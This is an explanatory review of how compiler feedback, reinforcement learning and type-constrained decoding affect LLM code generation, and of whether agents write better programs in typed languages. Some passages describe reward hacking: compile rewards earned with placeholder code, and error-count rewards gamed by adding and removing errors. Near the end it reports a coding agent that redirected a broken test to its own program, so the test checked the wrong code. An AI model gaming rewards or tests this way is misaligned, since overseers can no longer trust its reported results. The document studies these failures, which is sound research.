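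Run-time errors were even harder to repair. Between 63% and 75% of the programs, depending on the type of error, still crashed or no longer compiled after feedback. This may be partly because run-time errors come from deeper mistakes, so the difference doesn't show that compiler messages are that much better than run-time ones.

Other researchers find different proportions, probably because they set different tasks. *Translating Large-Scale C Repositories to Idiomatic Rust*, a 2025 paper about the translation tool Rustine, attributes most compile errors to ownership and borrowing. C programs often keep several pointers to the same data, so a faithful translation often breaks Rust's borrowing rules. Xiang and colleagues studied agents working in existing Rust projects, where 43.7% of the compile errors involved names and paths and 32.6% involved types and traits (a trait is a set of functions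 that a type must provide). None of the 13 most common error codes, which account for 84% of the errors, concerned borrowing, so ownership and borrowing can account for at most 16%.

When an error persists, repeating the compiler's message may not be enough, so Rustine adds a worked example of faulty code with the same error code, next to a corrected version. According to *AdaTrans* (2026), a paper on a similar translation tool, messages such as "borrowed value does not live long enough" remain opaque to general-purpose models, which often respond by moving the code into an `unsafe` block.

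### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 0.5 and *k* = 4, all four attempts fail with probability 0.5⁴, or about 6%, so the model succeeds about 94% of the time. By this formula, even a mediocre model should get nearly all its code to compile within ten or fifteen rounds.

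In the experiment by Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, models often failed to repair their code from compiler errors. On average, 34% of their first attempts compiled, and about one in five outputs still failed to compile after 15 attempts. If each attempt had had an independent 34% chance of compiling, only about one in 500 would still have failed.

One reason is that some tasks are harder than others. Suppose a model has a 90% chance on half of its tasks and a 10% chance on the other half. Its average is still 50%, but after four attempts it has solved nearly all the easy tasks and only 34% of the hard ones, for a total of 67% instead of 94%. If it always solves half the tasks and never solves the others, more attempts don't help.

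The other reason is that a model tends to repeat itself. If it calls a function that a library doesn't have, it is likely to call that function again in the next attempt. Deligiannis and Mehrotra also saw GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 repeatedly make a change and undo it in the next step. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues found that when they interrupted weaker models in the middle of a file to report an error, the models often wrote the same faulty beginning again.

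Extra suggestions helped RustAssistant less than the formula for independent attempts predicts. GPT-4 repaired 249 of the 270 small programs with one suggestion per step and 250 with five, while the formula predicts practically all of them. For the commits from real libraries, five suggestions raised the repair rate from 54% to 74%, while the formula predicts 98%. The five suggestions were probably much alike, because the researchers had set the model to vary its answers very little. RustAssistant also ranked them only by the number of compiler errors, so its ranking did not take into account whether a suggestion would pass the test.

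The formula can also underestimate the chance that a retry succeeds, because an error message gives the model information it did not have on the first attempt. In the changed-library task, the second attempt may well be more likely to succeed than the first. If the errors stay the same for two rounds, the messages are probably giving the model nothing new, and it makes more sense to add a worked example, start again or try another model than to send the same message a third time.

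### Training with the compiler as a reward

The methods so far change only the text the model reads. Developers can also use the compiler to train the model through reinforcement learning, where the model produces many answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers have done this with code since at least 2022. *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2025) lists several early systems, including RLTF, which uses both the fact that a program failed and the location of each error.

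A common method called GRPO has the model write several answers to the same task and compares their scores. Each answer gets the value

*A* = (*R* − *μ*) / *σ*

where *R* is its reward, *μ* is the average reward of the group and *σ* is the standard deviation. Suppose a model writes eight programs, and the reward is 1 for a program that compiles and 0 for one that doesn't. If two compile, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The two successful programs get a value of +1.7 and the others −0.6. Training then makes every token (a word or piece of a word) in the two successful programs more likely and every token in the others less likely, including the tokens of perfectly good lines.

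In *BoT-GRPO*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained small models to write web apps with React, a JavaScript library, and used the compiler's line numbers to set the penalty for each token. A token on a line with an error got the full penalty, a token one line away got three quarters, and a token four lines away got none. One of the models reached a compile rate of 80% up to 1.9 times faster than with ordinary GRPO. The reward also included scores from other models that judged the code and a screenshot of the app, so the compiler was not the only source of the improvement.

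If compiling were the only reward, a model could earn it without doing the task. A web app that displays a blank page can compile, but a judge that looks at a screenshot can give it a low score. Yang and colleagues used such a judge, which received only the user's request and the screenshot, not the code. In Rust, a function that should calculate a balance also compiles if its body is just `0` or `todo!()`, a placeholder for missing code that panics when run.

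Compiling also stops being useful as a reward once the model has learned to write code that compiles. If all eight programs compile, they all get the same reward, so *R* − *μ* is zero for each and training changes nothing, even if seven of the eight do the wrong thing.

Most researchers therefore combine the compiler with tests. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends basing the reward on running the program wherever tests are available, but notes that this signal is often sparse. A weak model may fail every test for a long time, so it needs some other sign of progress. In *Towards Reliable C-to-Rust Translation with Rule-Guided Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward for the finished program is −1 if it doesn't compile or passes no tests, and otherwise the share of tests it passes. Compiling alone doesn't raise this reward, though a separate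 score for the model's reasoning provides some guidance.

*Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback* (2025) proposes rewarding a model for each reduction in the number of errors, as well as for completing the task. The penalty for adding an error has to be at least as large as the reward for removing one, or a model could earn more by creating errors and then fixing them. Suppose a model gains one point for each error it removes and loses one for each error it adds. If it goes from five errors to two, back up to four and then down to none, it earns 3 − 2 + 4 = 5 points, the same as if it had removed all five at once. But a model that deletes the faulty code also earns five points, so the reward for completing the task has to outweigh the points for removing errors.

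### What is left when the compiler is satisfied

A repair loop that ends when the code compiles can leave a program that still gives the wrong result. One small program in the RustAssistant tests shifted the number 7.0 two places to the left, which Rust allows only for whole numbers. Shifting a whole number two places to the left in binary multiplies it by four, so the program should have returned 28. GPT-4 replaced the shift with a multiplication but kept the 2.0, so the program compiled and returned 14. Of the 20 small programs that GPT-4 failed to repair with five suggestions, 14 compiled but did not pass their test.

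This is a selection effect. A loop that continues until the compiler is satisfied removes the errors the compiler can detect, so most of the remaining errors are ones it can't. The figures from Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues for the translation task show how large the effect is:

| Outcome | Opus 4.8, no feedback | Opus 4.8, with feedback | Average of seven models, no feedback | Average of seven models, with feedback |
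|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not compile | 51.8% | 7.5% | 62.2% | 18.6% |
| Compiles but fails the tests | 16.2% | 31.5% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Passes the tests | 32.0% | 61.0% | 24.5% | 49.8% |

Feedback nearly doubled both the share of Opus 4.8's translations that passed the tests and the share that compiled but failed them. Without feedback, the compiler rejected about three quarters of the faulty translations. With feedback, it rejected only about a fifth, and a developer without good tests would have had no warning about the rest.

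About 66% of Opus 4.8's compiling translations were correct, with or without compiler feedback. For Qwen 9B, the smallest model, the share fell from 57% without feedback to 47% with it. A weak model that gets a program to compile on the first attempt has probably understood the task fairly well, but one that needs fifteen attempts may only have produced code that the compiler accepts.

Adding tests to the loop helps because the model then also has to correct the mistakes they reveal. But after enough rounds, the program passes every test the model can see, and the remaining mistakes are mostly in behaviour that those tests don't cover. Measuring how many remain requires tests that the model has never seen.

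## Does enforcing types while the code is being generated help?

Enforcing types during generation helps when retrying programs that failed to compile, but it does more harm than good when applied to every program from the start. In the largest comparison so far, six models solved fewer programming tasks with a type checker blocking their mistakes than without one. The main reason was that the checker supported only part of the language, so it also blocked correct code.

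### Blocking a token before the model writes it

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The software that runs the model draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. It stops when it draws a special end token. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At 0.1 the software nearly always takes the most likely token, and at 1 it uses the model's probabilities unchanged.

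Constrained decoding checks each token as the model generates it. A separate program, the constrainer, works out whether the text so far plus the new token can still become a valid program. If it can't, the software sets the token's probability to zero and draws again. Any program completed this way is valid. Unlike in the repair loop, the mistake never enters the text, and the model gets no error message.

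Developers widely use constrained decoding to make models produce well-formed data, such as JSON. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) says the method is popular because it is simple. For a data format, the method only has to enforce a grammar, for example that every opening bracket has a closing one. A simple machine that tracks which brackets are open can do this.

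### Why types are harder to enforce than grammar

A program can use the variable `num` only where its declaration allows, and that declaration may be a hundred lines earlier. The simple automata that enforce grammars cannot keep track of this. An ordinary type checker can, but it works only on finished programs. An unfinished function always contains errors, if only because its closing bracket is missing, so the type checker would reject nearly everything a model has written until the final token.

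The constrainer instead has to decide whether any continuation would make the fragment valid. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which presents a framework for building constrainers, illustrates this with a puzzle. A model has to write a sum of odd numbers whose total is even, and it has written `1+2`. The 2 is even, but the sum can still be valid because the next digit may turn the 2 into 21. The constrainer therefore allows another digit but blocks a plus sign, which would end the number and leave an even 2 in the sum.

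Types cause the same difficulty. In TypeScript, `10 - name` is an error if `name` is a piece of text. But it is fine as an unfinished fragment, because it can become `10 - name.length`, and the length is a number.

Nagy and colleagues note that a constrainer for a rich language cannot classify every fragment correctly, just as a type checker cannot classify every program correctly. If the constrainer allows a fragment that has no valid continuation, the model cannot complete a valid program, because constrained decoding never takes a token back. Designers therefore make the constrainer sound but incomplete, which means it allows only fragments that can become valid programs but blocks some that could have.

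### One line of TypeScript

Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, built a constrainer for a large part of TypeScript. One of their examples is this unfinished function, which should determine whether a text contains a whole number:

```typescript
function is_int(text: string): boolean {
    const num = Number(text);
    return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
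```

The second line converts the text to a number, so `num` has the type `number`. The function `parseInt` requires text as its first argument. Here is what a grammar check and a type check do with five possible continuations:

| Next characters | Grammar check | Type check | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `;` | Blocks | Blocks | The bracket after `parseInt` is still open |
| `ber` | Allows | Blocks | The name would become `number`, and no such variable exists |
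| `()` | Allows | Blocks | `num` is a number, so the program cannot call it |
| `, 10)` | Allows | Blocks | `parseInt` would get a number instead of text |
| `.toString()` | Allows | Allows | This turns the number into text |

Without the type check, the model CodeLlama 34B wrote `, 10)`, and the program did not compile. With it, the model wrote `.toString()`. (In plain JavaScript the blocked version would have run without trouble, because `parseInt` converts numbers to text by itself. Some of the compile errors that a constrainer prevents would never have caused a wrong result.)

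The constrainer is a prefix automaton, a machine that reads the program character by character, moving from state to state. Each state records the position in the grammar, the variables that exist so far and their types, and the type required next. After `parseInt(`, that type is `string`. Every state the automaton can reach leads to at least one complete, valid program, so the constrainer blocks only tokens that don't lead to a state.

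To keep this property, the automaton must not accept `parseInt(num` unless some continuation turns `num` into text. It finds out by searching a graph in which the points are types and the connections are operations:

1. The search starts at `number`, the type of `num`, and has to reach `string`.
2. Numbers have a member called `toString`, which is a function that returns text. This connection leads from `number` to the type "function that returns a string".
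3. Calling that function leads to `string`, so the search succeeds.

The constrainer therefore allows `num`, although it doesn't have the right type yet, and then allows only continuations that can still produce a `string`. If the search had failed, the constrainer would have blocked `num`.

The graph can be infinite. Every function in TypeScript has a member `valueOf`, which is a function that returns the original function and has its own `valueOf`, and so on. The search therefore skips most types more complicated than both the starting type and the goal, so it can miss a valid continuation, but only an unusual one.

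A more serious gap is that the constrainer supports only part of TypeScript. It does not support user-defined classes, most imports, or calls to functions defined later in the program. Mündler and colleagues wrote about 11,000 lines of code, whereas the official TypeScript compiler has more than 427,000.

### Fewer compile errors, slightly more correct programs

Mündler and colleagues tested six open-weight models with 2 to 34 billion parameters on TypeScript versions of HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming exercises with tests. The models had to write functions from a description, translate them from Python, and repair programs that did not compile.

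In the writing and translation tasks, type constraints removed about 75% of the compile errors on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP. A perfect grammar check would have removed only 9% and 5%. In one case, DeepSeek Coder wrote a loop to find a number's largest divisor but no return statement for when the loop found none. The constrainer blocked the function's closing bracket until the model added `return 1;`.

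The number of programs that passed their tests grew much less, by a relative 3.5% for writing and 5% for translation. For writing on HumanEval, the average pass rate of the six models rose from 57.5% to 59.3%. Repair improved by 37%, from a low starting point. Generation took 39% longer on HumanEval and 52% longer on MBPP, though a faster implementation could probably reduce the extra time.

Some compile errors remained because the guarantee covers only programs that the model finishes writing. For example, when the type constraints stopped CodeLlama from calling `sort` on a number, it wrote `toString` instead and then kept adding string operations until it ran out of tokens.

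### What the 94% figure means

On average, 94% of the compile errors in this study were type errors and 6% were grammar errors. The 94% figure has become a popular argument for typed languages. GitHub's *Why AI is pushing developers toward typed languages* correctly reports it as a share of compile errors, but then invites readers to imagine that "94% of your failures went away".

Most failures are not compile errors. In the HumanEval writing task, the models produced 3,816 programs, and the reported pass rates imply that about 1,620 of them failed:

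| Programs that failed | Number | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled, but failed the tests | about 1,330 | 82% |
| Did not compile because of a type error | 259 | 16% |
| Did not compile because of a grammar error | 33 | 2% |

Types can repair even less than 16% of failures. The constrainer removed 198 of the 292 compile errors, but only about 72 more programs passed their tests, which is 4% of all failures.

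The figure also cannot show that typed languages are better than untyped ones. Mündler and colleagues counted every compile error except grammar errors as a type error, including undeclared variables and missing return values. In plain JavaScript, some of these mistakes would fail at run time, and others, like the `parseInt` call, would be harmless. The 94% doesn't measure how many would have gone unnoticed without a type checker.

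### The same constrainer on every program

In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) tested the same constrainer with the same six models on a much larger scale. They used three temperatures and ran each setting ten times, which produced about 57,000 HumanEval programs. They also generated about 47,000 MBPP programs with the weakest and strongest models.

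The models passed more tests without the constrainer in every setting, and the difference was statistically significant in all but two. Qwen2.5 32B, the best of the six models, had a pass rate on HumanEval at temperature 0.1 of 82.3% without the constrainer and 72.3% with it.

More surprisingly, fewer of this model's programs compiled with the constrainer (90.9%) than without it (98.1%). In 3.5% of cases the constrained model ran out of time or tokens before it finished, and in others the constrainer itself crashed, so part of the harm comes from faults in one research prototype. But even among the programs that compiled, 80% passed their tests with constraints, compared with 84% without. For weaker models, constraints often raised the share of programs that compiled. At temperature 1, CodeLlama's share rose from 85.5% to 92.0%, but its pass rate still fell slightly.

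Here are the HumanEval pass rates from both studies at temperature 1, the only temperature they have in common:

| Model | Mündler and colleagues: without → with constraints | Biagiola and colleagues: without → with constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 29.1% → 30.2% | 28.5% → 26.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.6% → 58.3% | 59.2% → 53.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 69.5% → 71.2% | 70.4% → 68.4% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 68.9% → 71.1% | 71.2% → 61.8% |
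| CodeLlama 34B | 41.0% → 43.4% | 40.8% → 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 79.6% → 81.8% | 81.5% → 74.7% |

The results without constraints are similar in both studies, so the disagreement must come from how the researchers applied the constraints. Biagiola and colleagues applied them to every program from the first token. Mündler and colleagues first let the model write a program without constraints, and used the constrainer to generate a new one only if the first did not compile.

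They kept the programs that compiled unchanged to imitate a constrainer that supports all of TypeScript. Such a constrainer would never have interfered with these programs, because every beginning of a program that compiles has a valid continuation. The first study therefore estimates what a better constrainer could achieve, while the second measures what the existing one does.

But the imitation can only raise the score, because the programs it replaces don't compile and would fail their tests anyway. The replacement is also a second attempt, and Mündler and colleagues did not test how much a second attempt without constraints would have helped.

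Their repair task, which gave each model programs that had not compiled along with the compiler's message, allows a rough estimate of how ordinary repair compares with constraints. If the models had repaired their own failures as often as they repaired these programs, one repair round would have rescued about 67 of the 292 programs, nearly as many as the 72 that constraints rescued. Adding a constrained attempt whenever the repair did not compile would have raised the total to about 92. So constraints seem to add something to compiler messages, but for these exercises the messages alone do almost as well as constraints alone, and they don't require anyone to build a constrainer.

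### How an incomplete constrainer misleads a model

The harm comes mainly from the constrainer blocking correct code that it does not support. Biagiola and colleagues found that it would have blocked 982 (23%) of the 4,231 compiling programs that Gemma 2 2B wrote without it.

One of these programs counts the even and odd palindromes up to a given number, and it calls a helper function that it defines further down:

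```typescript
    if (isPalindrome(i) && i % 2 === 0) {
        evenCount++;
    }
    ...
function isPalindrome(num: number): boolean { ... }
```

TypeScript allows this order, but the constrainer does not. After the model writes `is`, the constrainer blocks `Palindrome` because `isPalindrome` has not been defined yet. It allowed `is` only because TypeScript has a built-in function `isNaN`, which tests whether a value is "not a number", so the model writes `isNaN` instead. The program compiles but counts the wrong things. In other cases the model repeated the same text until it timed out.

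Some invented probabilities show how the constrainer can make an unlikely name the most common result. Suppose the model would write `isPalindrome` in 90% of cases, `isNaN` in 0.1%, and in the other 9.9% would do without a helper and start with `String(i)`. The constrainer works token by token, so the model still starts with `is` in 90.1% of cases, mostly because `isPalindrome` begins that way. Only `isNaN` is allowed from there, so its probability rises from 0.1% to 90.1%. If the constrainer could remove `isPalindrome` from the complete options instead, the model would choose `String(i)` 99% of the time and `isNaN` 1%.

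*AdapTrack* (2025) reports a real case of this kind, in which constrained decoding raised the probability of the function `matrix_power` from 0.20% to 57.70%.

Biagiola and colleagues measured how far constraints push models into unlikely code. For a program of *n* tokens, they calculated

NLL = −(1/*n*) · Σ log *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model itself gave to token *i*. A token with a probability of 90% adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one with 0.1% adds about 6.9, so a high value means that the program contains tokens the model would rarely have chosen. At temperature 0.1, constrained programs had significantly higher values in 22% of the tasks and lower ones in only 2%. The highest values belonged to programs that ran out of time. In tasks where Gemma 2 2B found a correct solution both with and without constraints, there was practically no difference. This supports the view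 that constraints do little damage until they block the model's usual way of solving a task.

### Training the model to suit the constrainer

If the constrainer and the model don't match, developers can change either one. Biagiola and colleagues first changed the model. They trained the weakest and the strongest of the six with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same task, and rewarded every program that the constrainer accepted. At temperature 0.1, the HumanEval pass rates changed like this:

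| Model | With constraints: before → after training | Without constraints: before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 32.0% → 32.1% | 35.7% → 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 72.3% → 77.6% | 82.3% → 82.0% |

Qwen2.5 regained about half of the performance it had lost under the constraints, and it ran out of time or tokens much less often. Gemma's gap between constrained and unconstrained generation closed only because its unconstrained generation got worse. A likely reason is that the reward depended only on the constrainer's result and not on any test. The researchers also trained the models on tasks from the benchmarks used for testing, so the improvement may be smaller on new tasks.

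Judging by these figures, training a model for an incomplete constrainer is hardly worthwhile, because the trained model never did clearly better with constraints than without them.

### A constrainer without gaps

To test the other remedy, Biagiola and colleagues needed a constrainer that blocks no valid text. Nobody has built one for TypeScript's types, so they used TOML, a simple format for configuration files. Its grammar is small enough for a constrainer to cover completely. The models had to write 100 TOML documents from descriptions, ten times each, and the researchers counted how many matched the reference solution:

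| Model | No constraints | Complete grammar | Grammar that forbids a space before `=` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 31.3% | 48.1% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 40.3% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B | 62.5% | 62.5% | 1.9% |

With the complete grammar, the weakest model improved by half and overtook Qwen2.5. The strongest model did not improve, because it already made almost no grammar mistakes.

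The last column shows that even a small gap in what a constrainer allows can do damage. In TOML, `port = 80` and `port=80` mean the same thing, so banning the spaces doesn't limit what a document can express. But models nearly always write them, and when the constrainer blocked them, Qwen3-Coder-Next ran out of time or tokens in 97% of cases. Banning comments didn't harm any of the three models. So how often a model uses the missing features matters more than how many are missing.

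This experiment is good evidence that incompleteness causes the harm, because the researchers changed only one rule at a time. It is weaker evidence that a complete type constrainer would help, because TOML documents are data rather than programs and the constrainer enforced only grammar. For example, the constrainer didn't catch documents that define the same key twice, which made up 66 of the 102 invalid documents from Qwen2.5.

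### Stronger models and mistakes further up

All the TypeScript results come from six models released in 2023 or 2024, which are small and old by the standards of 2026. Newer models have little to gain from type constraints on such short exercises, because compile errors become rare as models improve. In the HumanEval writing task, Gemma 2 2B made 103 compile errors, the 9B version 45 and the 27B version 15.

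There would be more to gain on harder tasks. Even with Claude Opus 4.8, about half of the C-to-Rust translations failed to compile when the model got no feedback. But constrained decoding is difficult to use on such tasks for several reasons. It requires access to the model's token probabilities, which the providers of the leading commercial models don't offer in full. Those providers would have to build the constrainer in themselves, as some have done for JSON. The existing type constrainers also can't handle whole projects, because they don't support user-defined classes. And a constrainer for Rust would have to reproduce the rules of a compiler with more than 600,000 lines of code.

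Even a perfect constrainer would struggle with Rust's borrowing rules, because the mistake is often several lines above the place where it becomes unavoidable. Here is the log-entry function from the repair section again, cut off in the fourth line:

```rust
fn describe(entry: &mut String) -> String {
    let header = &entry[..8];
    entry.drain(..8);
    let urgent = header.
```

The constrainer has to block the final dot, because the dot makes the borrowing error certain. Before the dot, `header` could have been the start of a longer name, such as a function that the program defines later. Constrained decoding can't go back and repair line 2, so the model can only continue with a longer name that starts with `header`, which would be about as unnatural as `isNaN` in the palindrome program.

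Some of the same researchers have since tried another approach, generative compilation. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues also check the program while the model is writing it, but they use the ordinary Rust compiler. Their tool turns the fragment into a complete program by closing open brackets and inserting placeholders that fit any type. For the fragment above, it replaces the last line with a plain use of `header`, adds a placeholder for the missing result and closes the function. The compiler then reports the borrowing error, and the model starts again, given its fragment and the error message, so it can correct line 2.

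This means the tool can let a dead end through, because a later check or the final compilation will catch it, whereas a constrainer must never do so. The tool therefore aims never to reject a fragment that could still become a valid program, since rejecting such fragments caused the damage in TypeScript. It needs only the model's text, so it also works with commercial models. In most combinations of model and task, it led to fewer compile errors and more correct programs than giving the model compiler messages at the end of each file.

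## Do coding agents write more correct programs in typed languages?

Experiments so far don't show that coding agents write more correct programs in typed languages. The programmer Dan Luu had agents write two substantial programs in many languages, then scored the programs on tests the agents had not seen. Neither statically nor dynamically typed languages had a consistent advantage, though popular languages did somewhat better than obscure ones. On small tasks, agents usually use more tokens when they write in strict languages. The resulting programs might make up for this by having fewer security holes and being easier to maintain, but hardly anyone has measured either.

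### Two claims about the best language for an agent

The best-known case for strict languages is Greg Brockman's remark about Rust that "if it compiles it's ~correct", quoted by TonyBai in *Why Go Beats Rust for LLM Agents, Despite OpenAI’s Praise for Rust*. Matsakis found the remark partly true.

Daniel Szoke, who maintains Rust software at the monitoring company Sentry, argues in *Why Rust is the Ideal Language for Vibe-Coding* (2026) that it matters little whether an agent's first attempt runs. The Rust compiler sets limits the agent must respect and gives it specific feedback for the next attempt. If that is right, an agent may need more attempts in Rust than in Python and still finish with a better program. Matsakis (2026) adds in *RIIIR* that AI spares teams the steep learning curve that used to keep them away from Rust.

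Brockman's sentence is too strong if taken literally. When Claude Opus 4.8 translated C libraries into Rust, about a third of the translations that compiled failed their tests. But the claim could still be true as a comparison if an even larger share of finished Python programs were wrong. Testing that requires giving agents the same tasks in both languages.

Supporters of typed languages also disagree about how strict the language should be. TonyBai prefers Go because its simple syntax and mandatory formatting make all Go code look alike, and because an agent can get around Rust's compiler with unsafe code. Google, which develops Go, also argued for it in August 2026, according to the Japanese IT news site @IT. Go compiles quickly, so an agent can do more rounds of correction in the same time. Its large standard library gives a model fewer reasons to use an outside library that may not exist.

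The rival claim is that models do best in the languages they saw most often in training. Idan Gazit, who leads the research group GitHub Next, says in GitHub's *TypeScript, Python, and the AI feedback loop changing software development* that he wants explicit types as a quick way to check whether generated code is correct. He also says that a model that has seen a trillion examples of TypeScript and only thousands of Haskell will be better at TypeScript. Haskell has the stricter type system, so his two claims lead to opposite recommendations. The article presents no test results for either.

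Adoption figures show which languages developers choose, not whether agents write more correct programs in them. TypeScript overtook Python and JavaScript in 2025 to become the most-used language on GitHub, growing 66% in a year. But the same article reports that shell scripts, which have no static types, grew 206% in AI-generated projects. Rust's rise began before coding agents, and Meta (2022) had already added it to the languages it supports on its servers. Agents now write a good deal of Rust. Amplifying's *Rust Coding Agents*, a preliminary index, finds signs of an agent in 22.2% of Rust pull requests on public GitHub in May 2026. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes GitHub's port of the software that runs its Copilot agent, which came to 800,000 lines of Rust. OpenAI joined the Rust Foundation (2026) in June and is contributing $600,000,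 so Brockman's opinion of Rust comes from a company with an interest in the language.

### How much the training data matters

MySQL and Oracle SQL, two dialects of the database language SQL, differ mainly in popularity, so comparing them comes close to measuring the effect of training data alone. A comparison on HackerNoon tested five models in both dialects on 321 problems from LeetCode, a programming exercise site. LeetCode has one-fifteenth as many published solutions for Oracle SQL as for MySQL. Every model did worse in Oracle SQL, by between 9.7 and 18.7 percentage points, and differences above about 6 points were statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, solved 87.5% of the problems in MySQL and 76.3% in Oracle SQL.

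Most of the problems are older than the models, so the models may have memorised some of the answers, especially the MySQL ones, since more MySQL solutions are online. The gap may therefore partly reflect familiarity with these exercises, which would not help a model on a new task.

*The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (Wu, Anderson and Guha, 2026) tested coding agents with five recent models on 100 programming-contest problems, each to be solved in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml, a strictly typed language that few programmers use (2,000 sessions in total). The agents could run all the tests while they worked. Their accuracy hardly depended on the language, except that the small model Gemma did much worse in OCaml.

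The number of tokens depended on it much more. Some problems are far harder than others, so Wu and colleagues estimated a separate baseline for each problem and then calculated how much each language added. Here is the cost relative to Python for the three open-weight models:

| Model | Java | Rust | OCaml |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (26 billion parameters) | 0.85× (not significant) | 1.07× (not significant) | 1.44× |
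| Qwen 3.6 (35 billion parameters) | 1.21× | 1.20× | 1.69× |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.34× | 1.57× | 1.54× |

A model's familiarity with a language and the language's static types probably both affect how many tokens the model uses, along with other differences, such as the amount of text that even a simple Java program requires. The makers of these models don't say how much of each language they used in training, so Wu and colleagues refer to The Stack v2, a public collection of code with about 200 gigabytes each of Python and Java, but only 12 of Rust and even less OCaml. Familiarity alone doesn't explain the results, because Gemma uses about as many tokens for Java as for Python, but Qwen uses 21% more for Java and GLM 34% more. Static types alone don't explain them either, because Java and OCaml both have them, yet every model uses more tokens for OCaml.

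Most of the extra OCaml tokens went into failed attempts. Qwen typically needed one turn to reach a correct solution in Python and six in OCaml. In unfamiliar languages, the agents repeatedly produced code that didn't compile, and they sometimes wrote the program in Python first and then translated it. Szoke would not count this against strict languages, because the agents reached about the same accuracy in the end. But a strict language is worth the extra tokens only if the finished program is better in some way that the visible tests don't show.

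### A decoder and a document converter in many languages

Luu's experiments, published in 2026, come closer to testing this because he scored the programs on hidden tests. He was responding to the popular claim that dynamic languages suit AI better because they are concise. One source of this claim is Alderson's comparison of short programs from Rosetta Code, a website of solutions to small tasks in many languages. Programs in J, an extremely terse language, averaged 70 tokens, and Clojure programs averaged 109. C programs used 2.6 times as many as Clojure programs. Luu objected that a problem that can be solved in 70 tokens is very simple.

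In Luu's first experiment, OpenAI's Codex agent had to write a complete decoder for zstd, a compression format. It was given the official specification and its list of corrections, but no internet access and no tests. Codex used the model GPT-5.6 Sol at two effort settings, medium and ultra. It made 40 attempts in each language at each setting, and Luu scored every decoder on 34 tests.

The results depended on the effort setting. At medium effort, leaving obscure languages aside, the dynamic languages looked clearly better as a group, with more correct and cheaper programs than the static ones. At ultra effort, the results were mixed. A couple of static languages did best, and more static than dynamic languages were among the better performers.

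The second task was to write a replacement for Pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats. This time the agents had a set of tests, and Luu scored their programs on a separate set. Most of the ultra runs took more than 12 hours. He again found no strong relationship between the kind of type system and either correctness or cost.

Across both tasks, popular languages tended to produce more correct programs at a lower cost, though Luu describes the correlation for zstd as weak to moderate. Assembly and relatively obscure languages did poorly, although Clojure did much better on Pandoc than on zstd. Haskell's powerful type system gave it no particular advantage, and PHP did not do especially badly despite its reputation for bad code in models' training data.

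Before looking at the results, Luu had registered his guesses with friends:

| Guess | Confidence | Luu's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic languages have no general advantage over static ones | 95% | Seems correct |
| Static languages do somewhat better at ultra effort | 60% | Not settled, but closer to wrong than right |
| Unusual, very concise languages such as J do not win | 98% | Seems correct |

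Static languages did no better relative to dynamic ones on the much larger Pandoc task than on the smaller task. This didn't support the guess of one of his early readers that dynamic languages would be better for small programs and static ones for large programs. But the two tasks differ in so many other ways that the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of program size.

A single peculiarity can determine a language's score, as Clojure's did on zstd. Clojure's usual conversion to a byte fails for values from 128 to 255, the upper half of a byte's range. The model used this conversion where it should have used another, so 36 of the 40 programs written at medium effort failed some zstd tests, compared with 5 of the 40 at ultra effort. An ordinary type checker would not have caught the mistake, because the problem was the size of the number, not its type. A document converter rarely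 needs such conversions, which is a major reason Clojure did much better at Pandoc.

Luu acknowledges weaknesses in his experiments. Agents set them up, and whenever he spent a minute looking for a problem, he found one. For example, the assembly agents at first wrote their programs in C and submitted the compiler's output, and the Haskell agents were told to avoid a standard library for handling bytes. By his count, he had more than 100 such problems fixed, and he expects that others remain. He has not published the code. At ultra effort, many zstd programs were so good that the tests could barely distinguish between the languages. In a third experiment, which used a board game with badly written rules, agents scored about zero in every language.

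His main caveat is that he used only two tasks. That is enough to refute a universal claim, such as that dynamic languages are always more efficient, but not to rank individual languages. Wu and colleagues' results suggest the same caution, because the problem the agent was solving accounted for between 73% and 97% of the variation in token use, depending on the model.

### Rust's two failures in a small benchmark

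*Which Programming Language Is Best for Claude Code?*, a benchmark by Yusuke Endoh, seemed to show that Rust made agents less reliable. Endoh had Claude Opus 4.6 write a very simplified version of Git, the program that records the history of a project's files, starting with the basic commands and adding more in a second phase. He covered 13 languages, two of them both with and without an added type checker, and ran each version 20 times. Counting each phase as a separate run, only three of the 600 runs failed, two in Rust and one in Haskell. Endoh thought this might be coincidence, but he pointed out that both languages have static types and unusual concepts.

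In one of the two failed Rust runs, the agent reported that the tests were wrong. Endoh took this for a hallucination, because all the Rust runs except those two had passed. Luu later examined the published code and found that one test was wrong. It looked for the finished program two folders up, where no such file existed, instead of one folder up. This wrong path caused both failures.

The other runs passed because the first Go agent, to get around the problem, had created a link from the missing location to its own program. From then on, that test ran the Go program, whatever language it was supposed to check. When Luu ran the test on the Rust programs themselves, they all passed.

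Another test could hardly fail, because somebody had written the same result into both branches. In simplified form:

```bash
if grep -q "parent: $COMMIT1" "$FILE"; then
    pass
else
    pass
fi
```

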